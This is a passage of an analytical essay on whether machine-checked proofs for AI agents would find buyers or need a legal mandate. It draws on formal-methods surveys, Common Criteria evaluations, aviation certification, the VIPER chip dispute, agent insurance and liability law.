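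These respondents have devoted their careers to formal methods, so it is unsurprising that they blame other people's training more often than the methods. *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2018) surveyed a more mixed group of 216 people, reached through professional networks and mailing lists. Of these, 72% had used formal methods in academic work and 50% in practice. They ranked scalability (how well the methods cope with large systems) as the toughest obstacle, followed by skills and education. People with more than three years' experience were significantly more likely to call scalability a tough problem, which suggests that training alone would not be enough.

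In Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey on formal methods, most respondents used them out of personal interest, and regulators were only a minor motive. Gleirscher and Marmsoler estimate that only 1 to 2% of the people they reached replied, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented.

Aviation shows that permission to use proofs does not create demand for them. Kelly Hayhurst of NASA told the 2009 workshop that the main standard for aircraft software already let developers use formal methods as another way to comply, but few had done so. The *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* questioned 31 people at nine American aerospace organisations, including Boeing and NASA. The main barriers were education, tools and the industrial environment, which included contracts, schedules and staff turnover.

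None of these surveys covered PCC in particular, and all of them predate AI systems that could write difficult proofs. An agent that writes its own proofs makes the shortage of trained engineers less important, but it does not give a company a reason to care about harm to its customers.

### Whether anyone reads the proof

An older objection is that proofs about programs would not be worth paying for even if they were cheap. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians become confident in a theorem only as others read its proof, discuss it, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which also brings many errors to light. A proof that a program is correct is long and dull, and nobody outside the project has a reason to read it, so the three concluded that such proofs would never earn the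 same trust.

The usual reply to the 1979 argument is that a machine can check every step, so nobody has to read the proof. PCC depends on this reply, which holds for the steps themselves. But people still have to read the policy, the rules of proof and the checker, so the argument still partly applies. Few outsiders had reason to study Special J, and the false rule in it went unnoticed for more than three years. When somebody used a flaw in Lean to "disprove" a famous conjecture, other users isolated the flaw within three days. Lean's large community of users who depend on it probably helped, though two cases are limited evidence.

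If a scheme gets more scrutiny as more people use it, one with few users is less trustworthy, which gives newcomers another reason to wait. For agents, this favors shared contracts. Only two parties may ever read a contract for one family's holiday, but if a million customers use the same payment template, banks, competitors and security researchers have reasons to look for mistakes in it.

### Costs and gains for AI agents

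With AI agents, the costs and gains fall on more parties than they did with PCC:

| Party | What it would pay for | What it would gain |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Training models to find proofs | A product that cautious customers will buy |
| Firm that deploys the agent | Contracts, computing time for proofs, and safe actions that the checker blocks | Fewer costly mistakes, and access to services that now refuse agents |
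| Counterparty, such as a bank | A checker and an exact description of its own service | Fewer bad requests, and business it now turns away |
| Insurer | Working out which losses a certificate prevents | Fewer claims |

AI developers have a reason to pay for proofs that the producers of the 1990s lacked. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who led work on a general framework for guaranteed safe AI, says that AI companies are eager for hard tasks to train their models on. A proof checker can grade the answers automatically, and a checker that demands correctness in every case is harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests. Models therefore get better at writing proofs whether or not anyone asks for certificates. The effect is close to the certifying compiler's cut in costs in the example with 100 producers, but it is happening without any help from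 consumers.

A firm that deploys an agent on its own accounts is both producer and consumer. It pays for the proofs and saves the money a prevented mistake would have cost, so it doesn't have to wait for anybody else. But such a firm can often enforce a spending limit with an ordinary run-time check. A certificate is more useful when somebody who doesn't trust the firm has to rely on its agent.

Descriptions of the tools that agents use may be the hardest part to finance. Proof-Carrying Contracts uses the example of a travel contract, where the proofs depend on an accurate model of what a hotel's booking service can do. The hotel knows its service best, but it gains little from writing the model unless many customers send agents that need one. A single customer cannot afford to study every hotel. A large booking platform could write one model for thousands of hotels, so platforms are more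 likely than hotels to write the first models.

### Banks and insurers

Banks have so far refused outside AI agents, which is cheaper than checking proofs. *When An AI Agent Calls Your Insurer, Who Sent It?* (Hinton, 2026) cites reports that at least five large American banks block these agents from customer accounts, and that the brokerage Charles Schwab stops Muse, a personal agent from Meta, from moving money.

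These refusals show that counterparties worry about agents, but not that they want proofs. Hinton quotes Jamie Cuffe, whose company Pace sells AI agents, as saying that when an agent calls, an insurer has to establish who sent it and what it may do. A signature can establish who sent the agent, and a certificate could help establish what it may do by showing that a payment stays within limits the customer has set. But a bank that has those limits on file can check the payment against them itself. A bank also loses little by refusing agents until its customers start leaving for one that admits them.

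Insurance is the most promising way to reward a firm for safety that benefits other people. Suppose, as another invented example, that an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a loss of 500,000 EUR. The insurer's expected cost is

`0.02 × 500,000 = 10,000 EUR`

If certificates prevented 60% of such losses, the expected cost would fall to 4,000 EUR, and the insurer could lower the yearly premium by up to 6,000 EUR without losing money. Certificates that cost less than the discount would then save the firm money, even if no bank asked for one.

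A market for such insurance is taking shape. Some insurers now exclude AI from their standard policies, and Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, reports on a separate policy that covers small firms for what their agents do. The start-up Harbor launched with $10 million to address the risks of deploying agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026). AIUC comes closest to a certificate scheme, combining insurance with a standard for the security and reliability of agents. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, argues that "the premium becomes the audit" and reports that the company has raised $40 million.

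That conclusion is premature. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market split on whether to cover AI at all, with no clear standard yet. To offer the discount in the example, an insurer would have to know that certificates prevent 60% of losses rather than 10%, and no one has the claims history to show that. Neely lists jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), hallucinations and data leaks among the risks that an insurer might price. A proof that a payment fits a budget addresses none of these directly. An ordinary spending limit might prevent most of the same losses and deserve the same discount. There is no public sign so far that any insurer offers a discount for machine-checked proofs.

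### What public money is paying for

The largest public investment in such proofs for AI is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it, and its original 2024 plan aimed to increase both the supply of proofs and the demand for them. Researchers would show that AI could do valuable work, such as running an electricity grid, under mathematical guarantees. Successful demonstrations would then help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

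The programme has since dropped much of its work on the demand side. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition for machine-learning research because Dalrymple expected ordinary AI models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. It later dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the original plan wrongly assumed the riskiest AI might not become openly available. By May 2026, Ammann judged in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

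The £18 million now goes towards open-source tools that help AI agents produce formal proofs. This makes sense for a public funder, since everyone can use the tools and no single company would capture the benefit. But the money is making proofs cheaper when AI companies are already doing so for their own reasons. Ammann acknowledges that a proof has value only if others are prepared to rely on it.

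Cybersecurity at least has buyers who would themselves bear the losses from an attack. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A grid operator that installs one protects its own equipment from the first day, even if no other operator installs one. The programme ends in 2027, and Ammann lists among its open questions how to maintain and govern the tools after that.

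## What a legal requirement would change

PCC's producers and consumers each waited for the other to start. A government can end that kind of deadlock by requiring one side to act. From July 2002, the United States required independent evaluations of the commercial security products that agencies bought for national security systems, such as those that hold classified information. *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the number of evaluated products as about 20 in January 2002 and 127 in February 2006, when laboratories were evaluating another 142.

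Other things may have contributed to this growth, but the timing suggests that the requirement worked. However, it created demand for evaluations and hardly any for proofs.

### The levels of the Common Criteria

The evaluations followed the Common Criteria, an international standard for assessing the security of computer products. Under this standard, the vendor writes a security target, which describes the product's security functions and its operating environment. The vendor can base the target on a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product. A commercial laboratory tests the product against the target, and a government body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

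Each certificate has an evaluation assurance level (EAL), which indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. A higher level does not mean that the product has more security functions. The last column follows the editions of the standard published since 2006.

| Level | Official name | Where formal methods enter |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Nowhere |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Nowhere |
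| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Nowhere |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Nowhere |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Parts of the design use a notation with defined meanings |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | The vendor supplies a formal model of the security policy |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | The vendor also specifies the functions and main design formally, and proves that they agree |

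Even EAL7 does not require a proof about the program's code, which is what PCC supplied. Vendors also had little reason to seek EAL7. GAO reports that the countries in the recognition arrangement, 22 of them by 2006, accepted each other's certificates only up to EAL4. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) had to test products above that level itself. A vendor with an EAL4 certificate could already sell in all 22 countries, so formal methods would have raised its costs without opening another market.

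Even the lower levels were expensive and slow. In the scheme's early years, American laboratories said an EAL2 evaluation cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months. An EAL4 evaluation cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years. Nextgov's *GAO* (2006) quotes Daniel Kent of Cisco, who thought six months would be ideal but found that 10 to 18 months was common, by which time a product could be obsolete. Of 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 10 told GAO that the versions on the official list were not the latest. Each new version needed a fresh evaluation or at least a check of the changes.

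### How vendors narrowed the evaluation

Microsoft obtained an EAL4 rating for Windows 2000 under NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999). The profile is meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and for protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts to breach the system security". It assumes that administrators are neither careless nor hostile, and that any other system the computer communicates with is under the same management. The last assumption is false for a computer connected to the internet.

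The laboratory had also examined one particular version, Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and a single patch, as METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security* points out. Anyone who installed a later security patch was running software the laboratory had not examined. The certificate was accurate, but a buyer who knew only "EAL4" would probably have thought it covered more. Microsoft later had Windows XP, Windows Server 2003 and Windows Vista certified under the same profile (listed in Microsoft Press' *Microsoft Windows Security*).

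Vendors could also narrow an evaluation after it had started. GAO explains that if a laboratory found a flaw in a security feature, the vendor had to either fix the flaw or remove the feature from the evaluation.

The evaluations did some good. Officials of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which ran the American scheme, told GAO that laboratories found flaws in nearly every product and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. But the laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with the vendors, so NIAP had never collected the data and nobody could show whether the scheme improved security overall. Jonathan Shapiro of Johns Hopkins University, one of the scheme's main critics, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that evaluation was no worse than other kinds of inspection but "not cost-effective".

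By 2023, NIAP was having products evaluated against requirements written for their type of technology. That should make it harder for vendors to choose easy requirements, though someone still has to write good ones for each type.

### What a proof earns in aircraft software

Aviation regulators do not require proofs but give developers credit for them. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, dates from 2011. It sets a number of objectives that depends on how much harm a failure could do:

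| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

Many of the objectives concern reviews and tests. A supplement, DO-333, explains how a developer can meet some of them with formal methods instead. Suppose a function must never command a rudder angle of more than 20 degrees. A developer would normally test it with typical inputs and with inputs at and just beyond the limits. Under DO-333, a proof that covers every possible input can replace those tests.

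To get this credit, the developer must use a sound method and justify every assumption. Testing can also reveal unintended code, because a line that no test reaches may be there by mistake. A proof doesn't run the code, so the developer must find another way to show that the requirements are complete and that the program contains nothing unintended. If the proof is about the source code, the developer must also show that the compiler preserved the property. Some tests on the real computer remain compulsory.

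Airbus had replaced some tests of individual functions in its A380 software with proofs even before the supplement appeared. A developer that does this saves the cost of the tests, which can be considerable at level A. PCC offered its producers no such saving. But the incentive exists only where a proof costs less than the tests it replaces.

### VIPER and the word "proved"

In 1986 a British government advisory council suggested that mathematical proof should eventually be compulsory for any system whose failure could kill more than ten people. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, tells how a microprocessor called VIPER seemed to be a major step in that direction. John Cullyer and two colleagues at a Ministry of Defence laboratory designed it for uses in which an error could kill. They described the chip at four levels and wanted a chain of proofs to connect them:

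| Level | What it describes |
|---|---|
| A | What each instruction does |
| B | The steps in carrying out an instruction |
| C | The chip's main components and their behaviour |
| D | The individual logic gates |

The laboratory hired the University of Cambridge to check the upper part of the chain by computer. Cullyer had needed three weeks to prove on paper that level B agrees with level A. Avra Cohn's computer-checked version took six person-months and more than a million inference steps. Cohn then tried to connect level C to level A, but stopped in May 1988, after more than seven million steps, without finishing the proof.

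Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, explains how little the finished part established. Levels A and B both represented the unit that does the chip's arithmetic by the same expression. Write it as `alu(x, y)`. The proof only had to use

`alu(x, y) = alu(x, y)`

which is true whatever the unit does. The proof would therefore have been just as valid for a chip that subtracted when it should add. Cohn also found minor errors in the descriptions of levels A and B that did not seem to be in the finished chips. The manufacturers had apparently worked from different documents, so even a complete proof would have been only loosely connected to the product.

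By then VIPER was on sale. A small company called Charter Technologies sold the software tools for it under licence, and the technical press announced that mathematicians had proved the chip free of design faults. In April 1988 a defence minister told Parliament that he expected to see it in critical equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard (1988)).

Cohn's critical report reached the laboratory the next month, but Charter claimed not to have seen it until mid-1989. This comes from a July 1990 Computer Weekly article that Windley (1990) passed on to other researchers in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. The article also reports that VIPER's first commercial user, an Australian maker of railway signals that had been working with the chip for 18 months, was threatening to sue for misrepresentation.

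NASA had meanwhile commissioned its own assessment. *Report on the formal specification and partial verification of the VIPER microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991) found too little evidence that anyone had proved the gate-level design correct. The laboratory had connected levels C and D by simulating the chip and checking cases, and Brock and Hunt were not convinced that it had covered every case. Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of a draft.

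Charter sued the ministry in the High Court in January 1991, alleging, among other things, that the claim that the chip had been proved correct was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested this, and Charter went into liquidation before the trial, so no judge ruled on what it means to prove a chip correct.

The ministry had a reasonable case, but Charter and the Australian company had relied on the false claim that a proof existed. A minister told Parliament in May 1991 that nobody had found an error in VIPER's design, and that no other microprocessor on the market had been tested so rigorously (Hansard (1991)). MacKenzie also attributes the poor sales to the chip's slowness and to customers' preference for processors they knew.

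A PCC checker would have prevented that part of the dispute, because it rejects unfinished proofs. It would not have detected that the proof left out the arithmetic or that the chips followed other documents. A buyer has to read the theorem to find that out, but would not know to do so from an advertisement that reduces the theorem to the word "proved".

### A standard that required formal methods

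The ministry went ahead with a requirement despite the dispute over VIPER. Its draft standard for safety-critical software, Def Stan 00-55, caused controversy in 1989 (Tierney, 1991, *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*). The interim version of 1991 required companies that supplied such software to the armed forces to use formal methods, but it allowed exceptions.

SHOLIS, which advises a ship's crew on whether a helicopter can operate safely, was the first system built to attempt all the requirements of the UK's Interim Defence Standard 00-55 (Chapman describes the project). Its developers proved about 9,000 verification conditions and later reported that proofs about the specification had found faults much more efficiently than any stage of testing. This is probably the best evidence that a requirement can lead companies to do useful proofs.

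But the ministry declared the standard obsolete in April 2005, expecting a related standard to provide guidance on software. Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, reports that the ministry decided to reissue the old standard because this guidance proved hard to find and the old standard was still among the most frequently downloaded.

A defence ministry is also unusually well placed to impose such a rule. As the customer, it pays for the proofs through the contract price and can drop a requirement that turns out to be impractical. A government that regulated private AI agents would impose the cost on other people.

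### AI rules in December 2026

No AI law or published bill appears to require machine-checked proofs from agents. The closest ideas are the gatekeepers in ARIA's original plan and the hardware Tegmark and Omohundro propose, which would not run unproved code.

In the United States, the main new commitments are voluntary. Six companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports the signing). They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they have since accepted:

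| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a compliance review by an independent board committee |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House has considered making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

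Audit firms have already complained that the accord needs rules for auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls the lack of them a giant loophole, and an executive of another firm argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that careful auditors need protection from cheaper, careless ones. Both firms sell audits and could gain from such rules, but experience with the Common Criteria supports their argument. Vendors there also chose their own laboratory and negotiated the price, so it mattered that a government programme accredited the laboratories, reviewed them every year and checked their results.

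Unlike the accord, the European Union's AI Act is law. It requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties until December 2027 and, for AI built into products such as machinery, until August 2028. The Act does not require formal proof. A company might offer a proof as evidence of robustness, but no European counterpart of DO-333 specifies how much credit it would get.

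Standards for agents are at an earlier stage and mostly concern identity and permission. The US standards agency NIST began an initiative on agents in 2026 that covers both. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from 2025, uses signed documents called mandates to record what a customer has authorized. A shop can use a mandate to confirm that the customer approved a purchase of up to 200 EUR, but the mandate proves nothing about what the payment will do.

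### Two laws compared

The effect of a legal requirement would depend heavily on what the legislature required agents to prove. A law could require an AI agent to prove that each payment keeps the customer's account within a limit, or it could require every agent to prove that each of its actions causes no serious harm.

| Question | Payment limit | No serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | A financial regulator writes the formula, and the customer sets the limit | A regulator would have to define serious harm for every activity |
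| Who runs the checker? | The customer's bank | No single organisation sees all of an agent's actions |
| What happens on refusal? | The money stays in the account, and the customer can approve the payment in person | The agent stops, possibly halfway through a task |
| What does an update require? | Nothing when the model changes, and a new rule version when the formula changes | A review whenever anybody discovers a new way to do harm |

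The formula for the first law could be

`settled + pending + amount + fee ≤ limit`

The term `pending` is needed because a customer may have several agents. Suppose the limit is 1,000 EUR, payments of 600 EUR have settled, and two agents each want to pay 300 EUR at once. If both proofs start from the settled total, both are valid because each shows a new total of 900 EUR, but together the payments bring the total to 1,200 EUR. The bank therefore has to handle the requests one at a time and count the first as pending before it checks the second, which then fails.

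The bank has every number in this formula, so a sensible law would require banks to enforce the limit and let them choose how. Proofs would be useful mainly for cases such as a script that calculates refunds from customers' replies.

If a bank refuses an insurance payment because the agent's proof arrived late, the customer may lose cover, so the law should make the bank tell the customer at once and give a reason. When the regulator changes the formula, it can number the versions and let banks accept the old one for a while, as Java's developers did when they introduced stack maps.

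For the second law, an agent in state `s` would have to prove that its action `a` satisfies

`for every state s′ that a could lead to from s: s′ contains no serious harm`

Nobody has a general formula for the last four words. The phrase "could lead to" is also a problem, because an agent that emails a recipe cannot prove that the reader has no allergy, and one that repairs a program cannot prove that no hospital depends on the old behaviour. Taken literally, the rule would block most useful work.

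The regulator would then have to grant exemptions or replace the requirement of no serious harm with something measurable. Even the much narrower American policy of 2002 let agencies defer compliance case by case when no suitable evaluated product existed. A substitute such as "the agent contacts only approved addresses" might be a good rule, but if the law treated proof of compliance with it as a certificate of no serious harm, it would repeat the mistake made with VIPER.

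There is also no point that every action must pass through, where a checker could be placed. A bank payment cannot happen without the bank seeing it, but an agent can write a harmful program on its owner's computer without asking anyone. Keeping the checker up to date would be a constant burden, because a newly discovered weakness in widely used software could make an action dangerous hours after it was proved safe.

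### Who is liable for a certified action

Under the payment law, most losses could be traced to one part of the scheme. Suppose again that the limit is 1,000 EUR:

| What went wrong | Who should probably bear the loss |
|---|---|
| The bank's checker accepted an invalid proof, and 1,100 EUR left the account | The bank |
| A payment company left a fee out of the description of its service | The payment company |
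| The customer entered 10,000 EUR as the limit by mistake | The customer, unless the bank's form was misleading |
| The regulator's formula omitted pending payments | Nobody obvious, unless the law names someone |
| The agent paid 900 EUR to a fraudster | Whoever bears it under existing fraud rules, because the certificate did not cover the recipient |

These allocations are suggestions, not existing law. The fourth row is the awkward one because everyone except the regulator did what the law required. It would also be the usual case under the law against serious harm, where the most likely faults are in the definition of harm or the description of the world.

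Governments may be reluctant to bear the loss themselves. In 1991 a member of the British Parliament asked whether the Ministry of Defence would take full responsibility for any death or injury caused by design errors in the VIPER chips used in its own systems. The minister replied that any such question would be dealt with "in the light of the relevant legal considerations".

A certificate could also protect the company that caused the damage. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a catheter that burst inside a patient, the US Supreme Court decided that federal approval of a medical device before its sale blocks most state-law claims that the design was unsafe. If Congress gave agent certificates the same effect, a person harmed by a certified agent might have nobody to sue, and AI companies would have a strong interest in keeping the certified rule weak.

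European law gives manufacturers less protection. Its revised product liability rules cover software and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court may presume that a product was defective if it violated a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Obeying the rules does not in general excuse the manufacturer, unless the law itself required the defect. If the law required certificates, a missing one would therefore help the victim's case, but a manufacturer with a valid one could still be liable. The rules cover injury and damage to property or data but not purely financial losses, so they would not cover most bad payments.

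Certificates might be more valuable to courts as evidence. *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable* (Marshall, 2020) argues that people wrongly believe that computers are fundamentally reliable. English law once required a party that relied on computer evidence to show that its source was reliable, but later dropped this requirement. Courts then used evidence from Horizon, an accounting system that turned out to be faulty, to convict hundreds of people who ran post offices.

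If a bank keeps each certificate together with the rule and the version of the checker, an expert can repeat the check years later, and the court need not presume anything about that step. The court would still have to ask whether the records were true. A proof that every balance follows from the recorded transactions could expose an error in the arithmetic, but not a missing transaction.

### Weighing the case for a mandate

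The best argument for a mandate is that it can get both sides to start. The number of evaluated products grew sixfold in about four years after the American requirement, and SHOLIS shows that a requirement can lead to proofs as well. A mandate also gives everyone the same rule to prove, which PCC never had.

The best argument against a legal requirement comes from the same history. A general-purpose operating system could satisfy the profile that Microsoft used, at a price its vendor would accept, but the profile assumed there would be no hostile attackers. A regulator that insists on proof will face similar pressure to choose rules that agents can be proved to follow. It is easy to prove that an agent stays within a spending limit but not that it is honest with customers, so a law might protect customers well against overspending without protecting them any better against deception.

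People may then trust the certificate too much. In 2017 researchers discovered ROCA, a flaw that made some encryption keys far easier to break. Several products with Common Criteria certificates had the flaw, according to *IEC 15408*, an encyclopedia article on the standard. Uncertified products have flaws too, so this doesn't make certification worthless. But a customer who stops checking because a product is certified may end up less safe than one whose product has no certificate.

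Cost is a more serious problem for small firms than for large ones. An evaluation that costs $300,000 adds 30 cents per customer for a company with a million customers and $300 for a company with a thousand. Machine-checked certificates could be much cheaper, though the descriptions of tools and services might not be. If a regulator published approved descriptions for common services, small firms could use them too. If each firm had to get its own descriptions approved, the mandate would favour the companies that already dominate the market.

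The last objection, that agents can run in countries that do not require certificates, only slightly weakens the payment law. An agent on a foreign server can still spend money from a German account only through the German bank, which can refuse the payment. A law against serious harm would have no such intermediary to enforce it. A criminal could download an openly available model and run it abroad without a certificate, so the law would mostly burden people who were already willing to obey it.
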